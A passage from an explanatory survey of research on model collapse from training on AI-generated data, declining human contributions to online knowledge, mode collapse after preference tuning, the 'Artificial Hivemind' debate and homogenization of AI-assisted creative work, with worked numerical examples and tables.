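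The heights in a sample are slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is too low on average, by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* samples (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*). With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% with each fit. It falls from 100 to 99 after the first fit, about 98 after the second, and about 37 after the hundredth, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the average is still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm in the model's output has then fallen from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100.

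Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Each estimate is still randomly too high or too low, and these errors multiply. An estimate 10% too high followed by one 10% too low leaves 99% of the original variance (1.1 × 0.9). After 100 generations with the correction, the variance in a typical run has fallen from 100 to about 36. The average over many runs is still 100 because a few runs end with very high variance.

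In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) restate Shumailov's proof for this corrected version. The variance eventually shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance between the fitted average and the true one grows without limit. Any error in the average carries over in full to the next round (a gain of one), because each new sample centres on the previous estimate, and every refit adds a new error.

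### Keeping the old data

Suppose the researchers in this example add each new batch of 100 heights to everything collected so far, instead of throwing the old heights away. The original measurements then stay in the data, and each new batch has less influence, since the second is half of the pool and the hundredth is 1% of it. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/*n* of its true value, where *n* is the number of original real samples. With 100 people, that minimum is 98%, even if the researchers never measure another person.

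Keeping old data limits the damage, but the researchers need new measurements to correct the errors in the first sample. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if any fixed share of each batch is real, the fitted curve converges to the true one, even if nobody can tell the real heights from the generated ones.

But convergence can be extremely slow. With only real data, doubling the amount of data halves the squared error of the average, and the rate is essentially the same as long as less than half of each batch is generated. When 90% is generated, halving the error requires multiplying the amount of data by 32. At 99%, it requires multiplying it by about 10¹⁵, so the guarantee has no practical value, and software that could identify the real samples would help a great deal.

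The bell curve is also a favourable case, because heights do follow one. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extend the positive result to a broad class of models. If the models meet standard statistical assumptions and each batch is large enough, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also construct cases that violate the assumptions, in which the first model is excellent but the second is often bad, even though the training set still contains all the original data. These cases are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the assumptions, at least approximately.

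*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports another negative result, for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each model learns from a mixture of fresh real data and the previous model's output, and one approximation in the method, called truncation, is enough to make successive models drift away from the real data. Turgeman and Tirer kept all the old images and had somewhat better results. Their diffusion models improved on the first one whenever each batch included some real photographs, but the improvement eventually stopped when generated images dominated.

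### What developers actually do

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define the word differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but another team looking at the same graph thought collapse had been avoided.

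Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulating data is much closer to real practice than replacing it, because developers do not delete their human data after training each model. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and its third on 15 trillion. Their point is a strong argument against the most alarming predictions. Turgeman and Tirer also note that generative models have kept improving dramatically while AI output has spread across the web. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare cases a serious risk, and average performance can hide that loss.

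Le (2026) measured this loss in successive language models in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. One set of experiments used a very simple model, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, that predicts each word from the previous two. Another used OPT-125M, a small neural network already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

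| Training text for each new model | Rare words kept, simple model | Perplexity compared with first simple model | Rare words kept, OPT-125M | Perplexity, OPT-125M (47 at first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 7.7 times | 59% | 102 |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times | 69% | 68 |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times | 81% | 56 |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times | 89% | 52 |
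| All past text kept | 100% | 1.3 times | – | – |

(The results are after 12 rounds for the simple model and 10 for OPT-125M. "Rare words kept" refers to the training text, so it is bound to be 100% when all past text is kept.)

OPT-125M kept more of its rare words partly because each round of training started from the same original network, which had already been trained on other text containing them. Even 10% fresh text stopped the decline in both cases, though only at a noticeably worse level.

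Accumulation doesn't fully protect against loss in practice, because developers also filter their data, and a filter that favours likely text can speed up the loss. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125M's output that the model scored as most likely, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when he kept a random half.

Facts also change. Le trained models on text about 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, with 30% fresh text in each round. When nobody moved, a model that continued from its predecessor's parameters named the right city for 65% of people. When 40% of people moved between rounds, this fell to 28%, and the model gave an out-of-date city for another 21%. Models that learned only from fresh text were right for about 53% in either case and rarely gave an out-of-date city. No archive of human writing can solve this problem, because someone has to find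 out where people live now.

### Why people might stop finding out

People may write less when they can ask a model instead, but most theories of model collapse take the supply of fresh human data as given.

Le models the choice between finding out an answer for oneself and asking an AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out takes effort equivalent to 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. Asking the AI takes almost no effort, but the answer may be wrong. At first the AI is accurate because most people still find things out and write down what they learn. Asking therefore has the higher net gain, and more people do it. They then publish what the AI told them, including facts that have since changed, and the next AI trained on this text is less accurate. Accuracy falls until the AI is right 70% of the time, when asking and finding out are equally worthwhile.

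Everyone then gains 0.7 on average, the same as before the model existed. Evolutionary theorists call this result Rogers' paradox, in which copying others spreads because it takes less effort than learning firsthand, until the population is no better off than it was without copying. If 5% of facts change with each new model, about 12% of the training text must still come from people who found out the facts themselves.

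The paradox is less severe when finding out takes some people more effort than others. If this effort ranges from 0 to 0.6, those who need more of it benefit from asking, and the average gain rises to 0.84 in one of Le's examples. The average gain rises further, to 0.93, if people can test an answer with an effort of 0.05 and look for the right one only when it fails. Le has tested these predictions only in simulations, so it is uncertain whether real users would behave this way.

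### General and personal knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) explains in more detail why people make the effort to learn. Here people have to work to get evidence, whereas they already had it in the earlier case of an AI that averaged a society's beliefs.

Their model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from personal knowledge, which is about one person's circumstances. A doctor, for example, needs to understand diseases and know the patient's symptoms. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. In the model, personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as knowing a patient's symptoms doesn't help someone choose a treatment if they know nothing about disease.

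Effort produces both kinds. A programmer who tracks down an unusual bug fixes her own system, and she may also learn something that would help other programmers if she wrote it up. She gets most of the benefit of the fix but hardly any from what others would learn, so she ignores their benefit when deciding how hard to work. Economists use the term "externality" for an effect on others that a person has no reason to take into account, and this one is a learning externality. Because of it, people would put in too little effort even without AI.

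The AI in the model gives advice about a person's own circumstances and nothing else. The more accurate the advice, the less a person gains from their own effort, and the less they add to general knowledge. General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and new software keep appearing. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, *K*, which is high when people's shared beliefs are close to the truth:

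next *K* = 1 / [1 / (*K* + new contributions) + change in the world]

If the change in the world is 0.05, people must contribute 1 unit to keep *K* at 4, but only about 0.22 to keep it at 2. When knowledge is scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter.

Whether knowledge can vanish depends on how much effort people make as it becomes scarcer, and therefore on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When knowledge is scarce and the elasticity is 2, halving the stock of knowledge halves effort. That is still more than enough to maintain the smaller stock, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, halving the stock cuts effort to an eighth. That is too little to maintain the smaller stock, so it shrinks further and the reward for effort falls again.

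When the elasticity is above 4, shared general knowledge declines to zero if it falls below a certain level. More accurate AI advice raises that level, and once the advice is accurate enough, the knowledge declines to zero from any starting point. Below 4, no such level exists, but more accurate advice still reduces the amount of general knowledge that people maintain in the long run.

### Why the best accuracy may be in the middle

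More accurate advice helps people immediately and harms general knowledge later. Suppose a decision succeeds only if general and personal knowledge are both right. With weak AI, general knowledge is right 90% of the time and personal knowledge 60%, so 54% of decisions succeed. Better AI might change these to 85% and 80%, raising the success rate to 68%. If still better AI changed them to 60% and 95%, the success rate would fall to 57%.

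Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point (which may be zero) and then falls. As advice improves, it has fewer mistakes left to prevent, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. But better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare in the model, because it makes effort more rewarding and spreads the results further.

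The proposed policy is to add random noise to the AI's advice. If general knowledge is too low to recover otherwise, a regulator first suppresses the advice entirely so that people have to learn for themselves. The regulator then allows advice again but caps its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. If general knowledge is still high, the regulator needs only the cap.

Setting the cap would require very accurate measurement. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in very large communities, the ratio of the best precision to the precision at which collapse begins approaches 1/*α*, where *α* describes how quickly the cost of effort rises. A trap exists only if *α* is below 1.25, so the best precision is then at least 80% of the precision at which collapse begins. A regulator who set the cap a quarter too high could cause the collapse it is meant to prevent.

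### Objections to the collapse result

In the model, everyone is identical and learns only to solve their own problems. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real populations include experienced people whose main activity is passing on knowledge, as grandmothers in hunter-gatherer societies provide for children who are not their own. An AI that answers a novice's question doesn't remove these people's motive to teach. Even a few of them would keep passing on some knowledge when everyone else stopped contributing.

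This would rule out a complete loss of knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady supply of knowledge from AI-generated data to their model, knowledge can no longer fall to zero and stay there. However, society can still settle at a low level of knowledge, and more accurate personal advice still lowers that level. The learning externality therefore remains despite Robbins's objection.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort in the model. It probably varies a lot between occupations, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability. An elasticity above 4 also seems high, because a 10% fall in the reward for learning would then cut effort by more than a third. This may be realistic for someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work, but it is less plausible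 for a surgeon.

Kallel and El Louadi's other main objection is that AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins. It can also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's quick fix into documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities in extensions and show that their main results hold if AI improves knowledge sharing only moderately and AI-generated knowledge can't fully replace human effort. Those are strong assumptions, and the second may already be false in fields where a computer can check the results.

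Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could enforce a cap on accuracy, because no developer wants to make its product worse and a country that imposed a cap alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage. They prefer the model's other remedy, getting better at collecting and sharing human knowledge. That seems right, especially since it would help even if the elasticity is too low for a collapse.

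### When wider use makes AI worse

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, AI causes harm by being accurate. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a different problem, in which AI gets worse as more people use it.

In the paper's model, two people collaborate on a product and share its benefit equally. Each can do their half of the work, leave it to AI, or do nothing. In one example, a product made entirely by people is worth 4.5 to each person, and working costs each of them 2. Without AI everyone works, and each person gains 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Using AI costs 1.5. A product made entirely by AI is also worth 4.5 when almost nobody uses AI, but its value falls steadily to 2.5 as use rises to 100%, because later models train on more AI output. The size of this fall, 2, is the strength of the collapse.

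The paper's payoff matrix gives these results as use increases:

| Share of people using AI | Value of a product made entirely by AI | Average gain, people who do the work | Average gain, AI users | Average gain, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 12.5% | 4.25 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

People keep switching to AI until half the population uses it, because until then users gain more than non-users. By that point everyone is worse off than before AI existed, even though switching made sense for each person who did it. Average welfare is highest when an eighth of people use AI, but it is then only slightly above its level before AI.

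The outcome depends on whether people would do the task without AI. They bear the whole cost of their work but get only half of its benefit, so they will do a task that costs 2 only if it is worth at least 4. The next table uses the same costs and shows average welfare before and after AI arrives.

| Task | Weak collapse (value falls by 0.4) | Strong collapse (value falls by 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 4.5, so people do it without AI | 2.5 → 2.6 | 2.5 → 2.25 |
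| Worth 3.5, so nobody does it without AI | 0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.375 |

AI always helps with tasks that people would otherwise skip, because poor work is better than none. Baumann and colleagues give the example of transcribing meetings, where the output is also unlikely to become training data. Their examples of tasks where AI causes a loss include fiction, journalism and scientific research, which people value enough to do themselves and which later models learn from. They also suggest that people who get used to AI for routine tasks may start using it for these tasks out of habit, which would increase the loss.

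All the losses depend on the assumption that AI quality falls as use rises. If quality didn't fall, everyone in the first example would switch to AI and gain an extra 0.5. With these numbers, AI reduces welfare only if universal use would lower the value of its work by more than 0.5, or about 11%. Baumann and colleagues do not estimate the actual drop, and the research on accumulated data suggests it could be small in many fields. Their model also assumes that AI cannot improve for other reasons or do better work than people. It is best read as a warning about fields where fresh human work is essential and AI output is hard to filter out, rather than as a forecast for the whole economy.

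### Are people contributing less?

Most of the direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. The number of new questions per month fell by more than three quarters, from 108,563 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 25,566 in December 2024, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). These counts don't show how much of the fall ChatGPT caused. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar websites and estimated that activity fell by about 25% in the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

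Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which questions disappeared. They used an AI system to classify 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in subjects that already had many questions on the site, and AI systems are likely to answer questions on those subjects well.

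Although the share of advanced questions rose, their number may have fallen. If these percentages held for the whole site, it had about 16,300 advanced questions in November 2022 and, even at 54%, only about 13,800 in December 2024. This is still much less worrying than an equal loss of every kind of question, because repeated questions about how to write a loop add little to public knowledge, and programmers continued to ask about new subjects. For example, the share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose almost nineteenfold.

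Reddit has not followed the same pattern. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-detection software found too few AI-written posts to hide a fall in human posts even as large as the 8.3% that an earlier study of Reddit had reported.

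Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found differences between types of community as large as the effects that other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. For instance, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but had already been falling at about that rate. Earlier researchers who lacked a suitable comparison group could therefore have mistaken an existing trend for an effect of AI.

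That criticism casts more doubt on the exact estimates for Stack Overflow than on the general conclusion. A decline of 18% a year would reduce activity by about a third in two years, but new questions on Stack Overflow fell by much more. Easy questions on well-covered subjects also disappeared, as one would expect if programmers were asking a chatbot instead. Reddit may have been less affected because people go there partly for other people's experiences and company.

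People can also ask fewer public questions without learning less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may now happen in private chats and company documents. A chatbot's developer may still be able to train on those chats, but a programmer who has the same problem next year can't find them with a web search.

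## Why language models give typical answers

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question often get nearly the same answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and told the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the model keeps producing its most likely answer (the mode) when many others would be just as good. It can occur in a single model trained entirely on human data, unlike model collapse.

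A base model, which has only learned to predict text, gives varied answers. Much of that variety disappears in later training, when developers use human ratings to make the model more helpful.

### From a mild preference to near-certainty

Training on ratings rewards the model for answers that people would rate highly, and penalises it for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reward mixes quality with familiarity:

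reward = quality + *a* × log(base probability)

The base model learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text, so the probability it assigns to an answer measures how familiar that answer is. If *a*, the weight raters give to familiarity, is above zero, raters have a typicality bias, which means they prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers.

Let *b* be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The mathematical solution to this training problem multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(reward/*b*). The familiarity part of the reward then becomes an extra power of the base probability:

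tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^*k* × e^(quality/*b*), where *k* = 1 + *a*/*b*

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If all the answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for each and cancels out.

Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If *a* equals *b*, the exponent *k* is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Larger exponents favour the most probable joke much more strongly.

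| Exponent (*k*) | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A mild preference for joke A can therefore produce a model that tells almost no other joke, if the penalty is weak enough. If a developer trained a new base model only on the output of the model with an exponent of 2, then tuned it the same way, joke A's share would rise from 66% to 87%.

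When a question has one right answer, the quality factor should determine the output, and the model should always give that answer. The exponent matters most for jokes, stories and advice, where many answers are about equally good, so familiarity determines which one the model gives.

### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated *a* at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other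 answer than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it is less clear why. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. Zhang and colleagues also rely on older psychological findings, such as that people tend to like things more when they have seen them before.

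The size of the effect is more doubtful. The estimates of *a* come from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. For a joke of 20 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 therefore corresponds to only about 0.03 in the formula. If *b* is 0.1, the exponent is about 1.3, and the three jokes have probabilities of 55%, 28% and 17%. Typicality bias probably pushes models toward familiar answers, but on these figures it would not by itself make a model nearly certain to give the same one.

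Other parts of training also reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that traced a stock pattern of lighthouses and the name Elias in one open model's fiction to 3,053 stories in its later training data. It also cites evidence that most of the loss of variety occurs when models learn from preferences, and that training on examples of good answers preserves variety. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites another comparison in which some model families lost the most variety while learning from examples.

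### Asking for several answers

A model's most likely reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but if asked for five, its most likely reply is a list, and people seldom write lists that repeat the same joke. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers and the probability of each. The model writes these probabilities as part of its text, so they may not match the ones it uses internally.

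The researchers measured variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The variety score is 0 if all the answers have identical embeddings and 100 if the answers are unrelated. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table gives the variety scores, averaged across models, with the human ratings in brackets.

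| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Verbalized sampling multiplied the variety score by 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for a plain list produced 59% to 89% of that increase, though human raters saw little benefit from the list for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no general advantage in asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it reached 93% coverage with a plain request for all the answers and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

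So the probabilities may add little in some tasks, but asking for several answers clearly helps. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, so training on ratings had hidden much of that variety without erasing it. However, the model has to write answers that nobody may use. The basic version also lowered quality somewhat, as judged by another language model, though less in larger models. Larger models showed no loss when asked to reason step by step before answering.

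Developers can also change how they train models. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data, or that reward novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Switching to another company's chatbot may not produce more varied answers if all the companies train on similar text and ratings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages. They collected 50 answers per model to each request and compared the answers' embeddings, with a similarity of 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social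 media page, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in a description of phone cases.

These numbers seem high because randomly paired answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that this baseline is too weak. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a tone, even if a person wrote one of them. In one version of their text, Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

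Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 70% to 72%, so an average similarity of 71% between two models' answers is about what one would expect from answers with different ideas.

Models still repeat ideas under the stricter comparison, but the repetition is much less extreme than the original baseline made it look. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for pairs of answers from the same model, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

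The re-examination also disputes the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as forming two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, and many other metaphors appeared in small numbers. In answers from 15 newer models, the figures were 81% and 14%. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested, which made it a favourable choice of example.

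This corrects the description of the clusters, but a pool of answers in which nine out of ten metaphors compare time to a river is hardly diverse. It is unclear whether people would do any better, since they have long made the same comparison and neither team had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot study, but suspected that language models had written most of the submitted answers.

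Jiang and colleagues concluded that training needs to change to make answers less similar, partly because min-p sampling, a different method of choosing each next word, had left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there was no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other sampling methods.

They then tried five rewordings of the request on 12 topics and 15 models, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. The most effective rewordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. They did not test the quality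 of the answers. Prompting makes the most common answer less frequent, but some of the measured variety may be in wording alone.

### When models vary too much

A model's answers can also be too varied. A researcher who uses a model to simulate answers to an opinion survey wants the same spread of answers that people would give. Skobelev and colleagues compare the model's spread with people's by calculating, for each, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises it to 0.50. The ratio of 0.50 to 0.38 is about 1.3. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied.

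The researchers tested four small models already tuned to follow instructions. On questions from three large surveys, three of the four gave answers that were too uniform, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar pairs of programs were in structure, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers did (a ratio below 1). Further training on human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1.

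Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap must disappear as a model's probabilities approach those of the people it imitates. This is encouraging for designers who want accurate reproduction and have enough human examples, because more examples bring a model closer to what people write. It does not solve the problem with ratings, because collecting more ratings from people who prefer familiar text only gives a more precise estimate of that preference.

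### What happens to people's work

People often edit a model's suggestions or combine them with their own ideas, so typical answers don't necessarily lead to typical work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 28 studies with 8,214 participants to see what happens in practice. It reports effects in standard deviations, so studies that used different scales can be compared.

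People who used AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53). The benefit was larger for laypeople, at 0.65 standard deviations, and there was no clear benefit for academic or business participants. But the ideas of people who used AI were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse as a group.

The diversity figure is much less certain than the size of the whole review would imply. It comes from six experiments in four of the studies, with 1,017 participants, and its confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33. Without the most extreme result, the effect falls to 0.66. All the studies date from before May 2025 and most often used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size could be quite different with current models or other tasks.

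In the best-known of the four studies, a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote short stories. One group had no AI help, another could get one plot idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Raters judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes and extends this experiment.

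Wan and Kalman report a 10.7% increase in similarity with one AI idea and an 8.9% increase with up to five. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, average similarity was 89.96 without AI and rose by only 0.87 and 0.72 points, respectively. The percentages come from dividing these increases by about 8 points, which is probably the range of scores among the stories. The effect was statistically clear, but a reader comparing two stories would probably not notice it.

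All the AI ideas in that experiment came from the same prompt, so different writers received similar plots. Wan and Kalman changed this by having a model invent ten fictional writers with different backgrounds and tastes, then generate 30 plots in the style of each. People wrote 97 stories with or without these plots, and the similarity between stories did not differ significantly across the groups. It averaged 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one AI idea and 90.2 with up to five.

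The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result fits the idea that people's work becomes more alike because they receive the same suggestions. A designer can vary those suggestions without asking users to do anything.

Users may not ask for variety, because they rarely see the answers other people get. In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda (2026) argues that people who work with AI get plenty of practice steering and polishing its output, but little practice judging whether someone else would have produced the same thing. The argument is theoretical, though Mikeda cites a study in which people often did not realise that their essays were becoming more alike.

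### Who accepts the default

Work can become more alike even if users know exactly what they are giving up. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, show this with an economic model of a competent AI that has no typicality bias. The AI has information about how tastes vary across the population but not about the particular user's taste, so it gives her output suited to the average taste unless she explains what she wants.

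For example, suppose people's preferred style for a cover letter ranges from formal to chatty, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A user who works with the AI bears two costs:

total cost = expected squared distance from her taste + effort of explaining it

A more precise explanation takes more effort, and a perfect one would take unlimited effort. She can instead write the letter herself and get exactly what she wants, which takes a fixed amount of effort, set at 1 in this example. The values in the table come from the paper's formulas, with the effort per unit of explanation also set at 1.

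| User's taste | Best choice | Average style of the letter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | Explain her taste to the AI | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 2.0 | Write it herself | 2.0 | 1.00 |

With these numbers, 61% of people accept the default, 24% explain what they want and 15% don't use the AI. People with the most unusual tastes go to the most trouble, but they keep their own style. The largest change is among people with slight preferences, such as the user at 0.8, who find the default good enough that correcting it isn't worth the effort.

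The next AI learns from everyone's finished letters. Most of them are now exactly average, so it gives more weight to average tastes and less to requests for something unusual. People who want a chatty letter have to explain more, and some who used to explain their taste accept the default instead. In Castro and colleagues' simulations, if everyone has to use the AI, variety recovers briefly after the first round and then keeps shrinking, which they call a "death spiral".

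Letters can also cluster around a few styles. Once the training data contain a cluster of fairly chatty letters, the AI tends to respond to a detailed request for a chatty letter by writing one like those, which adds to the cluster.

People who can do the work themselves prevent a complete loss of variety. As the AI's output narrows, more people with unusual tastes stop using it, and the letters they write themselves enter the training data. The next AI can produce unusual letters with less explanation, so people return to it, and the narrowing starts again. Castro and colleagues prove that when working alone takes a finite amount of effort, variety either stays above some minimum or keeps rising and falling.

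The spiral also slows when users can explain their tastes more easily, for example because the AI remembers their earlier preferences. This is more attractive than waiting for dissatisfied users to leave, and it is consistent with the experiments in which a few extra words in a prompt made answers more varied. However, nobody has yet observed the full cycle in a real product, and the theoretical model reduces each person's taste to one number and assumes the person knows it perfectly.

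The recovery also depends on where the training data come from. In the model, the developer collects everyone's letters, including those of people who stopped using the AI. A developer that trained only on its own users' conversations and ratings would have no data from the people who left. The remaining users would appear well satisfied with the default, like the readers who stayed with Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service.

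## How AI systems produce results people did not expect

A model that learns from people's ratings gains nothing from a correct answer that the raters don't recognise as correct. Many of the most surprising recent results come from fields that have a better test, called a verifier, which checks whether an output is right regardless of what people expected. Proof-checking programs and laboratory measurements are both verifiers.

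### Searching with a verifier

The basic method has four steps.

1. Generate. The system produces many candidates, such as moves in a game, computer programs or steps in a proof.
2. Test. The verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, or gives it a score.
3. Keep or learn. The system uses the best candidates as new starting points, or trains on them so that it produces similar ones more often.
4. Repeat, starting from the improved candidates or the improved model.

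In the board game Go, for example, the rules determine who has won. A program can therefore play millions of games against itself and learn from the results, without copying human games.

A verifier makes rare successes useful. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a correct proof. Nobody would read 10,000 drafts to find one, but a computer can check them all. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and more than 99% after 50,000.

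A system can move further from the human examples by building on steps that a verifier has confirmed. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each. Each attempt at the whole proof would have a 1 in a billion chance of finding all three. If the verifier can confirm each step separately, the system needs about 1,000 attempts per step, or 3,000 in total. The finished proof may be unlike anything in the human examples, even though each step differs only modestly from them.

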